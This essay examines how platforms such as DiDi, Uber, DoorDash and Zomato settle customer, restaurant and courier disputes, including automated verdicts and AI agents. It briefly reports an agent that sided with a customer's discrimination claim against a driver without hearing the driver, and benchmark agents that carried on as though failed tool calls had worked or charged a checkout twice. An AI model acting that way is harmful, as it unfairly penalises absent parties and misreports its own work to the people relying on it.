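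KDASO therefore uses small classifiers to select rules for each case, much as RideJudge does. DiDi's researchers began with 75 human-written rules and ran the method on cases from August to December 2025. It generated 47 new rules, dropped 23 and merged 14, which left 85. The model received only 12 or 13 of them in a typical case.

### KDASO against DiDi's live system

On drivers' appeals, KDASO raised QwQ-32B's recall from 62.30% to 87.38%, but precision rose only from 72.49% to 73.42%. So the model identified many more at-fault drivers, but human reviewers had not found fault with about a quarter of the drivers it blamed. On cancelled reservations, the gain was mostly in precision, which rose from 38.78% to 80.39%.

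Accusations of bad faith were much less reliable in disputes about detours. Human reviewers, whose labels were DiDi's own standard, found bad faith in only 10.11% of the drivers whom KDASO accused of it. The other methods in the same test did about as badly, with precision between 9.72% and 14.43%. Intent is hard to infer from a route because a lost driver can take the same detour as one who wants a higher fare.

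Cheng and colleagues also compared KDASO with DiDi's existing online system on the latest available cases. These figures are for ordinary fault.

| Type of dispute | Live system, precision | Live system, recall | KDASO, precision | KDASO, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's appeal | 91.68% | 81.66% | 87.98% | 78.54% |
| Driver cancelled | 96.15% | 70.00% | 96.57% | 71.99% |
| Passenger cancelled | 88.19% | 45.69% | 88.51% | 47.14% |
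| Detour | 77.17% | 60.85% | 79.07% | 66.29% |
| Cancelled reservation | no earlier system | no earlier system | 81.88% | 63.05% |

The live system did better than KDASO on appeals, where a driver has already challenged a verdict. The researchers' summary leaves out this loss but mentions KDASO's gains in three other types of dispute. Two of those gains are tiny. The largest, for detours, may be unreliable, because the live system's detour figures are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for NL2FOL, an academic method that translates language into formal logic. One of the two sets may be a copying mistake.

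DiDi prefers to let some at-fault drivers off rather than blame innocent ones, which explains why precision is higher than recall. That is a reasonable way to protect workers, but when passengers cancelled, KDASO identified fewer than half of the drivers whom reviewers held at fault. A passenger who gave up on a driver who wasn't coming might therefore have to pay a cancellation fee.

Rewriting a rule can also make a verdict worse. In an example Cheng and colleagues constructed to illustrate this, a driver cancels because of a flat tyre and sends photos of it. The ordinary model clears the driver, but the model with KDASO's rules blames the driver because the photos have no embedded time and the car never reached the pickup point. A car with a flat tyre often can't reach the pickup point, so the rule treats a normal result of the breakdown as evidence against the driver.

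DiDi's staff review the generated rules before use and have adopted 40% of them. They reject many of the rules that would find someone liable, especially those that require only weak evidence. The company also checks new rules for unequal effects on different groups before launch, but the paper doesn't report the results. Neither of the DiDi papers reports what happened to drivers or passengers after a new model or rule went live.

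### Agreement with DiDi's reviewers

All these scores measure agreement with people who applied DiDi's rules. If a rule is unfair to drivers, a model that follows it perfectly will score 100% and still treat drivers unfairly. RideJudge also applies its method to predicting how quickly pets on an adoption website will find homes, and the method chose the correct time band 60.2% of the time. That is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict labels from mixed evidence, but it doesn't measure whether the model's verdicts in disputes are just.

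The human reviewers make mistakes too. DiDi keeps their accuracy confidential, and Cheng and colleagues assume it is 100% for comparison. It would help to know how often two reviewers agree on the same case. If they agree only 90% of the time, a model that matches one of them in 88% of cases does so about as often as a second reviewer would.

Because of errors in the labels, the model's true accuracy could be much higher or lower than its measured accuracy. Suppose that a dispute has only two possible verdicts, that reviewers are right in 90% of cases, and that the model agrees with them in 88.41%. Its true accuracy is 98.41% if it disagrees with the reviewers every time they are wrong, but only 78.41% if it repeats all their mistakes. RideJudge learned from such reviewers' verdicts, so it probably repeats many of their mistakes, and the lower figure seems more relevant.

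The papers also don't separate errors that hurt drivers from errors that hurt passengers. Their fault scores concern the driver, and a finding that the driver wasn't at fault could mean that the passenger was, the platform was, or nobody was. A delivery platform would need separate error rates for the customer, the merchant and the courier. Otherwise its overall accuracy could rise because it handled easy customer claims better, even while it wrongly charged more restaurants.

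### The same dispute, decided twice

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can reach different verdicts on identical evidence. This happened during the training of RideJudge. Wu and colleagues ran their partly trained model ten times on each case and kept the cases it got right between two and eight times, about 2,000 in all. They used these cases for the final stage of training, but they don't report how often the finished model still contradicts itself.

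Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose two agents each decide 90% of disputes correctly on a single try. The first has the same 90% chance of getting every dispute right, so its pass^8 is about 43% (0.9⁸). The second always gets the same nine disputes in ten right and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent's errors are easier to find and fix, but until someone fixes them, they affect the same kinds of people every time.

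The measure comes from *τ-bench*, the 2024 benchmark of airline and shop agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on one try in 61% of the shop tasks but succeeded on all eight tries in only 25%. Newer agents still show large gaps between single and repeated tries. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including shop refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims.

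| Agent | Success on one try | Success on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look equally good on one try, but GPT-6 Astra is far more reliable across repeated tries. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but reliably on only a few. In a refund system, this kind of inconsistency favours customers who keep resubmitting a doubtful claim.

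The shop tasks were the easiest of the five types on average, and Claude Opus 5 completed 80.7% of them on a single try. Most failures across the benchmark came from trouble with tools, such as when a lookup or update failed and the agent carried on as though it had worked. The simulated customers were cooperative, but their replies could vary between tries, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

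*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) found a smaller gap, over fewer tries, between average success and success on every try. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 16 systems, completed 85.53% of 555 tasks on average and 78.20% in all three rounds. It passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but even though the totals were equal, 15 tasks went from success to failure and another 15 went from failure to success.

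Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas in that benchmark, with an average success rate of 56.35% across the systems. In 650 runs, the agent's reply passed but the run as a whole failed. In one example, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice and doubled the customer's loyalty points, although its reply and the order of its actions both passed.

These benchmarks test whether an agent completes a task with a known answer, not whether it blames the right party, so a platform would need to test the agent repeatedly on its own past disputes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating tests more where results vary or mistakes matter more, and setting minimum acceptable results in advance. It also advises against combining the measures into one score. Separate scores would suit disputes well, because a combined score could hide a high rate of wrongly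 blamed couriers behind a high rate of correct refunds.

### Who speaks first and how well they write

A verdict could also depend on things unrelated to the facts, such as whose statement comes first, how fluently each person writes or which dialect they use. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the order of options can affect a model's choice. In their own study, GPT-4o tended to choose approaches near the top of the list, although the human annotators seemed to do so too. A model might similarly favor the customer if it reads the complaint before the restaurant's reply, but choosing from a list of approaches is very different from judging between two conflicting stories.

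Neither DiDi paper reports a test that keeps the facts the same and changes the order, style or dialect. QwQ-32B reached better verdicts when DiDi's rules were worded more like the way experts reason, which is some evidence that the wording of the rules matters. It doesn't show that a well-written complaint is more likely to succeed than a clumsy one.

DiDi's procedure favors drivers who know what to say. In the instructions that Cheng and colleagues publish, the model considers certain excuses only if the driver explicitly mentions them in a report, call or message. These include a breakdown, an accident, an impassable road, a health problem and a flat battery in an electric car. A driver who writes only "couldn't come" after a breakdown may therefore lose a dispute that another driver would win by describing the breakdown. The requirement means the model doesn't have to check every possible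 excuse, but it disadvantages drivers who write little or don't know the rules. The model could ask the driver why they cancelled.

Language matters particularly on platforms such as Grab, whose customers and couriers use many languages. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts tests of customer-service agents to Southeast Asian languages and measures success over repeated tries. Such a benchmark can show whether an agent completes fewer tasks in one language than in another. A platform would need to test the agent on disputes with two sides to find out whether it is also less likely to believe people who write in that language.

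A platform could take 1,000 past disputes and run each one twice, with the customer's statement first and then with the merchant's first. Suppose the verdict changes in 60 of them. Chance alone might explain that, since Gemini's results changed in 30 of 555 tasks when nobody had altered anything. The platform should first run the disputes twice in the same order to see how many verdicts change by chance, then check which side the changes favour. If 30 of the 60 favour whoever speaks first and 30 favour whoever speaks second, the order probably doesn't matter much. If 50 favour the first speaker, the agent has a bias that costs merchants money whenever the customer's complaint comes first, as it nearly always does.

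The same method works for style and dialect. The platform could rewrite a courier's statement in more polished language, have a fluent speaker confirm that the facts are unchanged, and compare the verdicts on the two versions. It would have to test short and incomplete statements separately, because a rewrite that adds a missing detail changes the evidence as well as the style.

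## What do automated refunds cost restaurants?

When a platform wrongly blames a restaurant, the restaurant often finds out from a debit in its accounts. DoorDash calls this an "error charge", and Uber Eats calls it an "order error adjustment". Their published terms don't distinguish between refunds that staff approve and those that software approves, so the restaurant loses the same amount either way.

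### When the restaurant pays

Under DoorDash's *Understanding Error Charges and Disputes* (2026), a restaurant may have to pay when a customer reports a missing, wrong or poor-quality item. The charge ranges from 25% to 100% of the item's price plus tax, depending on how serious the problem is. DoorDash typically pays for late deliveries, no-shows and food at the wrong temperature. It also pays if the customer reports an error 72 hours or more after delivery.

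Deliveroo's *Why have I been charged for this refund?* divides responsibility in a similar way. The restaurant pays for mistakes in preparation, ignored dietary requirements and misleading menus. Deliveroo pays for delays by its riders and for food that spills on the way, unless poor packaging caused the spill.

Uber Eats' rules vary by country. In Sri Lanka, Uber Eats doesn't charge merchants for complaints about the taste or quality of food. But Uber's British guide, *Your guide to Order Error Adjustments & Best Practices* (2024), allows charges for items in a poor state or close to expiry. An agent working in several countries could therefore charge a restaurant wrongly by applying another country's rules, even if it were right about what happened.

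A refund can take more from a restaurant than it earned on the order if the platform keeps its commission. Suppose the platform takes 25% of a $12 breakfast, so the restaurant receives $9. If the customer gets a full refund and the platform gives up its commission, the restaurant returns the $9 and earns nothing for the meal. If the platform keeps its commission, as Uber Eats does, the restaurant has to return $12 and loses $3 on top of the cost of the ingredients. For wrong orders, DoorDash calculates the charge "net of commissions", which suggests that it gives up its commission.

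### How long a restaurant has to object

The time limits and the events that start them differ widely. The table includes Just Eat, which lists refunds on a weekly invoice.

| Platform | Time to object | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats | 30 days | When the customer orders |
| DoorDash | 14 days online, then through support | When the courier delivers |
| Just Eat | 14 days | When Just Eat issues the weekly invoice |
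| Deliveroo | 7 days | When Deliveroo issues the refund |

An owner who checks the accounts once a week might not find a Deliveroo refund until the last day to dispute it. With Just Eat, the same owner would still have at least a week to dispute it. Deliveroo's online system shows refunds before the weekly accounts arrive, along with the reason for the claim and the customer's comments, but someone has to check it. If Deliveroo rejects the dispute, the restaurant has 72 hours to reply and ask for another review.

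Restaurants may also need better evidence than customers do. DoorDash asks every customer for a photo but requires one only from customers its systems have flagged, and only for certain types of error. Deliveroo doesn't always require evidence from restaurants either, but any photo or video a restaurant submits must show the order number or receipt, or a timestamp within 20 minutes of when the order was due or ready. Deliveroo suggests mounting a tablet above the packing table to photograph each order, or filming the area with CCTV.

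Such a photo would be good evidence that the muffin went into the bag. It would help less if a customer said that a closed box held eight nuggets instead of nine. It also can't show what happened after the courier left.

In Singapore, a customer collected an order directly from a home-based food business, with no courier involved, then reported missing items to foodpanda. MustShareNews' *Home-based business loses S$47.80 after alleged false missing-item claim* reports that foodpanda deducted S$47.80 from the business even though it had a photo of the food being collected. Foodpanda returned the money after reviewing the case. The photo may not prove that every item was there, but foodpanda could have asked for the seller's evidence before making the deduction.

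### Zomato's 50:50 rule

In 2025 Zomato tried charging restaurants half of each refund, without letting them reject the claim. Previously, when Zomato started a refund, the restaurant could accept or reject the claim, and Zomato paid the full cost if the restaurant rejected it. Zomato introduced the new rule gradually over several months, then suspended it after restaurants protested (Outlook Business, *Zomato Pauses 50% Refund Cost-Sharing Policy After Restaurant Partner Backlash*).

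Zomato argued that customers with unresolved complaints slowly stop ordering, which hurts both restaurants and the platform. StartupTalky's *Zomato Hits Pause on 50:50 Refund Policy with Restaurants* summarises emails in which Zomato told restaurants that resolving a complaint costs much less than losing a customer. Zomato also presented the 50:50 refund policy as a way to build trust and make the system fairer.

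One weakness of the old rule was that a restaurant that had forgotten the muffin could reject the claim and leave Zomato to pay the refund. But the new rule charged restaurants whether or not they were at fault. On a refund of 3, a restaurant that forgot the muffin would pay 1.50, half of what it arguably owed, and a restaurant that packed it would also pay 1.50. If restaurants were at fault in exactly half of all cases, Zomato would collect the right total, but part of it would come from restaurants that had made no mistake.

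One restaurant owner asked why a restaurant should pay for food that went cold because the courier got stuck in traffic or took a longer route. Others accused Zomato of cutting its own costs. Profit at Zomato's parent company had fallen by 78% in the latest quarter, but mostly because of losses in its grocery business, so the drop doesn't show whether that accusation was true.

Zomato's rule concerned who pays for a refund, and the main reports of it don't mention AI. The newsletter Think Ahead With AI nevertheless called it an "AI-powered refund policy" and said an AI system had replaced human review. Zomato may well have used software to approve refunds, but that claim needs support from the company's own documents. Restaurants' main objection would apply equally if a person had approved every refund.

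Zomato promised to relaunch the programme after considering restaurants' feedback, but it is unclear whether it did. The dispute continued in July 2026, when more than 1,000 hotel and restaurant owners in Bengaluru threatened to leave Zomato and Swiggy. One of their demands was an end to automatic deductions after customer complaints, according to Free Press Journal's *Bengaluru Restaurants Threaten To Boycott Swiggy & Zomato From August 15*. The president of one hotel association alleged that a restaurant earning 100,000 rupees through Swiggy often kept only about 40,000. The difference includes commissions, discounts and other deductions, so it doesn't show how much refunds cost.

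### Refunds paid with someone else's money

The breakfast set in the earlier example sells for 12. If commission is 3, and food, packaging and labour cost the restaurant 7, its profit is 2. The customer could receive a refund of 3 for the muffin's share of the price, or 12 for the whole breakfast. The table leaves out the small saving on ingredients if the muffin never left the kitchen.

| Who pays the refund | Platform's cost, refund of 3 | Restaurant's profit, refund of 3 | Platform's cost, refund of 12 | Restaurant's profit, refund of 12 |
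|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform pays all | 3.00 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| Each pays half | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | −4.00 |
| Restaurant pays all | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −10.00 |

If the restaurant pays the whole refund, the platform can make it four times as large at no immediate cost to itself. The restaurant would need the profit from six ordinary breakfasts to cover the larger refund.

The platform also gains from generous refunds, because a satisfied customer is more likely to order again. Suppose the larger refund costs an extra 9 and makes this customer's future orders worth an extra 5 to the platform and 2 to the restaurant. Together they lose 2, but the platform can still gain if the restaurant pays enough of the extra 9.

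| | Platform pays all | Each pays half | Restaurant pays all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's gain minus its extra cost | −4.00 | +0.50 | +5.00 |
| Restaurant's gain minus its extra cost | +2.00 | −2.50 | −7.00 |

With these invented numbers, the platform would choose the smaller refund if it paid the full amount, but the larger one if it paid half. A 50:50 split gives the platform the right incentive only if it and the restaurant gain equally from keeping the customer. They often won't, because a customer who stops ordering from one restaurant may order from another on the same app.

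According to industry comments on X that Outlook Business reports, Zomato typically started refunds for "high-value, power" customers who ordered a lot and rarely complained. One innocent reason to trust these customers is that people who rarely complain are probably more honest than people who complain constantly. Their loyalty is also worth the most to the platform, and under the new rule restaurants paid half the cost of keeping it.

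Debiting restaurants by default also gives the platform less reason to investigate. If it phones the restaurant, checks the courier's route and finds that the muffin disappeared on the way, it pays for both the investigation and the refund.

A language-model agent could learn the same preference if a platform used a penalty like the one in Meituan's voucher experiment but counted only the money the platform paid. The agent would then score better by making the restaurant pay. Meituan's experiment didn't include merchant debits, so this is an inference from how the scoring works. A platform could avoid the problem by counting every refund in the penalty, whoever pays it.

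Restaurants can protest or leave if a platform overcharges them. Zomato's retreat suggests that this pressure works when many restaurants act together. A small restaurant that gets most of its orders through one app has much less power on its own.

### When charging restaurants makes sense

There is a good argument for making restaurants pay for their own mistakes, since they can prevent them most easily. A cook can tick items off the receipt before sealing the bag, but the platform can't see inside it. DoorDash estimates that a clear, concise menu alone can reduce order errors by 20% to 50%, though it doesn't explain how it measured this.

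Suppose a kitchen forgets an item in 4 of every 100 orders, and each mistake leads to a refund of 3. Checking every bag costs 4 in staff time per 100 orders and prevents half of the mistakes, which saves 6 in refunds. A restaurant that pays the full refunds gains by checking. If the platform pays half, checking saves the restaurant only 3, which is less than it costs. Zomato's split could therefore have weakened the incentive to pack carefully.

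Restaurants have other reasons to be careful. Uber considers a restaurant's rate of inaccurate orders when it awards its "Top Eats" badge, and warns that errors can affect ratings. A false complaint might therefore harm an innocent restaurant beyond the debit, if the platform counts the complaint as an error.

The argument for charging restaurants fails when someone else caused the problem. A restaurant that checks each order against the receipt still can't stop a courier from dropping the bag, the platform from sending the courier to the wrong street or a customer from lying. A tamper-evident seal helps against theft during delivery, but a dishonest customer can break the seal and claim that an item was missing. Faked photos make such claims more convincing.

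Suppose another 4 in every 100 orders lead to complaints about food that the kitchen did pack. Refunding 3 for each would cost the restaurant 12 for every 1,200 of sales, the same as an extra 1% commission, however careful it was. If the platform refunded the whole breakfast each time, the cost would be 48, or nearly a quarter of the restaurant's profit of 200 on those orders. Grab's *How we taught LLMs to solve the missing muffins mystery* describes partial refunds, which would reduce this loss, but the restaurant would still pay for someone else's mistake or lie.

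The platform is better placed than restaurants to bear these costs. It assigns the couriers, decides how much evidence to require before paying, and can compare a customer's claims across many restaurants. It can also spread the losses over millions of orders. If it pays for the cases it can't resolve, it has a reason to improve its checks, although it may also become stingier with honest customers.

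### How often do restaurants win?

The merchant guidance from DoorDash, Uber Eats and Deliveroo doesn't include figures for how many debits restaurants contest or how often they win. The foodpanda case shows that restaurants can win, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often.

A low number of objections wouldn't show that the debits were fair. Suppose it takes a manager ten minutes to find an order, check the video and fill in the form. At a wage of 15 an hour, that costs 2.50. If the restaurant has an even chance of recovering 3, it gets back 1.50 on average, so it loses money by objecting. The smaller the debits, the more wrongful ones a restaurant will sensibly ignore.

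DoorDash also limits who can dispute charges and how often. Only someone with administrator or store-manager access can file a dispute, and DoorDash forbids restaurants from using outside companies to do it. A store that submits a very high volume of disputes in a short time may temporarily lose the dispute button, usually for no more than 72 hours. DoorDash presumably wants to discourage restaurants from disputing every charge, but the limit could also stop a restaurant from disputing a burst of false claims.

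A published win rate could also mislead, because it would cover only the debits that restaurants contested. If restaurants received 1,000 debits, contested 50 and won 40, they would have won 80% of their disputes but overturned only 4% of the debits. The other 950 might include hundreds of mistakes or hardly any. To find out, a platform would have to investigate a random sample of the uncontested debits and, while the restaurants still had the video, ask them what they had packed.

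## What do automated verdicts do to couriers?

A restaurant that loses a dispute usually pays for one order, but a courier can also lose future work, because platforms use complaints to decide who may keep delivering. The courier has usually left for another address by the time the customer complains, and may first learn of the dispute from a fine or a locked account.

### How a complaint becomes a penalty

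Platforms used software to assign blame before they had language-model agents. For *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), Chen, Lan and colleagues interviewed 15 couriers in Beijing in the summer of 2021, all of whom worked for the same large platform. The couriers said software decided who was responsible for each bad review, and the platform fined couriers 50 to 100 yuan (roughly $8 to $15) for each one attributed to them. One man said he had to make about a dozen deliveries to earn back 100 yuan.

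Some couriers believed that bad reviews also led the software to send them fewer orders. The platform keeps its method secret, so they were guessing. In records of 100,000 couriers, Chen and colleagues did find that those who were on time more often also delivered more orders per day. But this may be because experienced couriers are both faster and busier.

Couriers could appeal, and staff helped decide the appeals. One courier had left a meal in a locker because the building didn't allow couriers upstairs. The software counted the bad review that followed against him, but the platform removed it after he appealed. Four of the 15 couriers considered appeals generally fair. Another courier lost an appeal over what he saw as the restaurant's mistake and never learned why.

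The platform's clock also counted kitchen delays against couriers. It started when the customer ordered, so a kitchen that took 25 of the 30 minutes allowed left the courier with five. The courier could report a slow kitchen twice and get six more minutes each time, but only for that order. A courier carrying several meals would then deliver the others late too. An agent that examined only one of those other orders would find that the restaurant was on time and the courier was late.

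Couriers bear some losses without any verdict. One courier told Chen and colleagues that when food went missing, she usually paid for it herself to avoid trouble. A count of fines would miss these payments.

The most severe penalty is deactivation, which ends the courier's access to work. DoorDash's grounds for it include customer ratings, contract violations and fraud allegations, according to Terms.Law's *Gig Worker Deactivation Appeals FAQ* (2026). A complaint about a missing muffin could therefore count against a courier both as a low rating and as suspected theft. Uber excludes low ratings caused by problems outside a driver's control, such as traffic, and disregards some customers' allegations when it decides on ratings and deactivations. Both protections are useful, but the first works only if Uber can tell that traffic caused the delay.

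### A still dot on the map

Many complaints about couriers start with the live map in the customer's app. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China about these maps and the accompanying arrival times. Customers often took it as evidence of laziness or bad faith when a courier's dot stopped moving.

One customer who saw that the courier's dot wasn't moving assumed that the courier was "dragging out the time or busy with another order". Another criticised a courier who was actually passing through an area with poor phone signal. A third saw an order stuck at the restaurant stage outside rush hour and wondered whether the courier was slacking off or eating.

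Customers judged routes in the same way. One customer watched a courier approach, turn back and stop somewhere else, and concluded that he had sneaked in another person's order. The map didn't show that platforms often give couriers several orders at once, or that a road might be blocked. But one courier admitted that some colleagues do take on too many orders and end up on very winding routes.

The couriers knew that customers were watching them on the map and changed how they worked. One avoided shortcuts through areas without signal, because customers would see the dot disappear. Another had learned that waiting near the customer's address drew the most complaints, so would "move a bit" or message the customer first. A third sometimes delivered the order that looked worst on the customer's screen before a closer one. In these cases, the map led couriers to choose a slower route or a less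 sensible order of stops.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Meng and colleagues never heard from both the customer and the courier about the same delivery, and couriers may have played down their own rule-breaking. The penalties for complaints on Chinese platforms may also make couriers there more cautious than couriers elsewhere.

### Explanations from the platform

Customers told Meng and colleagues that they could accept a delay if they knew the reason, and couriers were tired of having to explain. The researchers therefore propose that the platform explain delays itself. It could show a range, such as 15 to 22 minutes, instead of an exact time, and list kitchen time and travel time separately. A customer might then see that the kitchen had four other orders to prepare first. Sensors in the courier's phone could help the platform tell whether the courier was waiting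 for a lift or riding along a road.

One courier suggested automatically recording when couriers arrive at a restaurant and when they leave. In a dispute, these records would show whether the kitchen or the courier was slow. Meng and colleagues want platforms to rely on such records instead of asking couriers for unpaid explanations afterwards.

They also warn that couriers must be able to challenge the platform's explanations. Otherwise, the platform might just replace the customer's guess with an official account that couriers can't question. The sensors could be wrong, or the platform could have caused the delay by combining too many orders, which it has little reason to disclose.

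Another proposal would let couriers press a button to report a closed road or a locked building. The app would mark the report as verified if another courier's data supported it. But couriers could coordinate false reports, and a courier working alone would have nobody to confirm a true one. Customers might then trust an unverified report less than no report at all. Meng and colleagues call this their most speculative proposal, and they haven't tested any of the designs.

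### When an agent reads the same map

An agent that treats tracking data as evidence could make the same mistake as the customers, though this is an inference, since the study didn't involve a language-model agent. DiDi's RideJudge already uses tracking data, and a delivery agent could too.

The agent might also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that couriers waste time on 5% of late orders, and that a long stop is five times as likely when they do. After seeing a long stop, the agent should estimate a 21% chance that the courier was wasting time. Now the customer complains that the courier was lazy, but is judging only by the dot on the map. The complaint adds no new evidence, so the chance is still about 21%. If the agent treats the complaint as a second, independent sign of the same strength, its estimate rises to about 57%, and it would then blame a courier who was probably innocent.

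To avoid this, the agent could ask what the customer saw or heard outside the app. "He told me he'd stopped for lunch" is new evidence, but "he didn't move for ten minutes" usually repeats what the app showed.

Couriers who have learned to look good on the map would also have cleaner records than those who take the quickest route. An agent trained on past verdicts could learn to favor the first group. New couriers would suffer most, since the couriers in the study learned these habits from experience.

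Sparse records can also lead an agent to wrongly favour the courier. This may have happened in Meituan's cold-pudding case, where the agent blamed the restaurant. The times when the courier left the restaurant and reached the customer's door would have been much better evidence for either side.

### A demand to suspend a driver

Complaints about a courier's or driver's conduct are harder to settle, because the customer may be describing a danger to other people. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* includes a simulated conversation between DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as the agent, and a 71-year-old wheelchair user who had booked an accessible ride from San Francisco's airport. He reports that the driver sighed at the wheelchair, refused to help load it and complained throughout the trip.

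The agent called this treatment unacceptable in its first reply. After the customer gave more details, it described the driver's words as demeaning and "a clear failure of our accessibility standards". It sent the case for a conduct review and gave the customer a $50 credit.

The customer wanted the fare back, a timeline for the review and confirmation that the driver wouldn't get accessible rides in the meantime. The agent refused the refund because the ride had been completed. It wouldn't confirm any restriction on the driver during the review, but promised an update within five business days. When the customer called the driver's conduct discriminatory, the agent agreed. The customer then left to complain to disability regulators.

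The agent agreed with the most serious accusation against the driver without hearing from him. A reviewer might have asked for his account later, but the agent never mentioned asking for it. If the reviewer reads that conversation first, the driver may have to argue against a conclusion the company seems to have already reached.

The agent should have demanded stronger evidence for the finding against the driver than for the refund, but it did the opposite. An accessible ride without help for the wheelchair arguably isn't what the company promised, so the agent could have refunded the fare under its instructions without a finding against the driver. The refund needed support from the company's record, but a record too weak to justify a refund was also too weak to show that the driver had discriminated.

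The customer's demand for protection was reasonable. If his account was accurate, the same driver could leave another wheelchair user stranded the next day, and a week-long review would not prevent that. He also had no obvious way to prove what the driver said. The researchers' criticism that the agent offered no concrete protective action is fair.

The company could have protected passengers without deciding that the driver was guilty. It could have taken him off accessible rides for a few days while it asked for his account and checked for similar complaints. He could have kept his other work, and the company could have made up any lost earnings. The agent would only have needed to tell the customer that what he described was serious and that the restriction was a precaution.

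### How often do drivers get their accounts back?

Platforms often suspend the whole account instead. Capital & Main's *Striking Back* reports that Uber and Lyft deactivate drivers while they investigate safety reports. Uber (2023) says it bans nobody over a safety report without human review, but a driver can still lose work before that review ends. According to Uber, many US states require it to remove a driver after a complaint of suspected impairment, even though the passenger may have smelled marijuana from an earlier passenger.

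The figures on reinstatement come mostly from ride-hailing and disagree sharply. *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (POWER Orlando, 2026), a report by Tatiana Walk-Morris first published in September, includes city data from Chicago. In New York, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed 341 surveys of deactivated drivers collected by a drivers' organisation. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports the results alongside a reply from the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals and gets some of its funding from Uber.

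| Origin of the figure | Drivers covered | Share who got their accounts back |
|---|---|---|
| City of Chicago data, January 2019 to July 2026 | More than 30,000 deactivated drivers | About 3.5% |
| New York survey | 154 Uber drivers who appealed | About 5% |
| Independent Drivers Guild, New York, 2024 | Cases the guild opened, with more than 4,000 drivers reinstated | 90% |

The two New York figures could both be accurate. Drivers who quickly got their accounts back had little reason to fill in a survey about deactivation, so the survey probably makes appeals look worse than they are. The guild's cases may include many temporary blocks that were easy to fix, since the guild says many drivers returned within a week. It has also questioned whether the survey responses were genuine.

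The Chicago data include drivers who never appealed, so the figure isn't an appeal success rate. It also doesn't measure how many deactivations were wrong, because a company would reinstate almost nobody whether it removed only dangerous drivers or ignored every appeal.

In the New York survey, 70% of the drivers deactivated by Uber and 76% of those deactivated by Lyft also said they got no warning. Uber replied that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud and safety. That figure helps show the scale of the problem, but it doesn't measure how many deactivations were mistaken. Lyft called the survey unrepresentative and said that a second member of its safety team reviews the evidence when a driver appeals.

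Individual cases show that ordinary appeals can miss mistakes. Uber reinstated several Chicago drivers after a television station took up their complaints, as ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports. The publicity may have influenced Uber, but drivers should be able to get a second review without it.

Couriers also lose income while they wait for an appeal. An Uber Eats courier named McDougall waited several months for reinstatement, according to WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation*. He worked overtime elsewhere to earn 70% of his previous income. An Uber spokesperson claimed that the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days. McDougall could be in the other 1%, and a quick answer can still be wrong. Even in three days, a courier who normally earns $100 a day would lose $300, as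 much as the refunds for 100 missing muffins at $3 each.

Many deactivations have nothing to do with customers' complaints. Gregory Hardin, who drove passengers and delivered meals for Uber, told Walk-Morris that the company deactivated him after he logged in from a new iPhone. A check for unfamiliar phones might catch someone using a stolen account, as may have happened in the fake-delivery case in Austin, but it can also flag a courier who bought a new phone. Briefly's *Deactivated accounts are one of gig workers' biggest challenges* reports that Uber Eats agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 New York couriers as part of a settlement over minimum pay, so the figure isn't evidence of 10,000 false complaints.

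None of these figures shows a language-model agent wrongly deactivating anyone. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* surveyed 727 deactivated drivers across the United States and describes "chatbot hell" and a broken appeals process. But it doesn't identify the chatbots as language models, and they could be older systems that choose from scripted replies. The surveys show what can go wrong when drivers appeal to an automated system, but not whether a newer agent would do better or worse.

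### Appealing in a second language

Nathaniel Hudson-Hartman, an organiser with Drivers Union Oregon who often hears from deactivated drivers, told Walk-Morris that Uber's and Lyft's appeals are harder for drivers who speak English as a second language because they run through an app. Lyft replied that it phones drivers during an investigation and emails them if it can't reach them, and Uber replied that people review every appeal. A phone call may help someone who speaks English better than they write it, but not someone who needs an interpreter.

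A language-model agent could improve the dispute process for couriers by letting them explain the problem in their own language and asking about excuses they forgot to mention, such as a breakdown. It could also collect the delivery photo and location record, so couriers wouldn't need to know which evidence matters.

There is little evidence on how well such agents work for couriers. Meituan's accuracy figure for its courier scenario doesn't show whether couriers won the disputes they should have won. A support agent could weaken a courier's case by mistranslating a statement or shortening "the guard wouldn't let me in" to "did not enter the building". The courier should be able to check the statement in their own language before the platform uses it.

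### What fair treatment would require

A courier can't answer a complaint without knowing about it. The platform should identify the order, explain the accusation and state the possible penalty. It should do this soon after the complaint, while the courier still remembers the delivery.

The courier also needs the evidence. Terms.Law advises DoorDash couriers to support an appeal with screenshots, delivery photos and messages. But few couriers take screenshots of a delivery that seems to have gone well, and the platform already has most of the useful records. Working Washington, an advocacy group, says DoorDash resisted releasing a courier's own delivery history during a dispute that kept him off the app for almost a year. His case concerned a legal benefit rather than a customer's complaint, but a courier accused of theft would need the same records.

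Sharing evidence can put customers at risk. A driver accused of harassment could use the time of the trip to work out who complained, and may know where that person lives. The platform might have to withhold some details. It has much less reason to do so for a missing item, where the courier mainly needs to know which order it was and what the customer reported.

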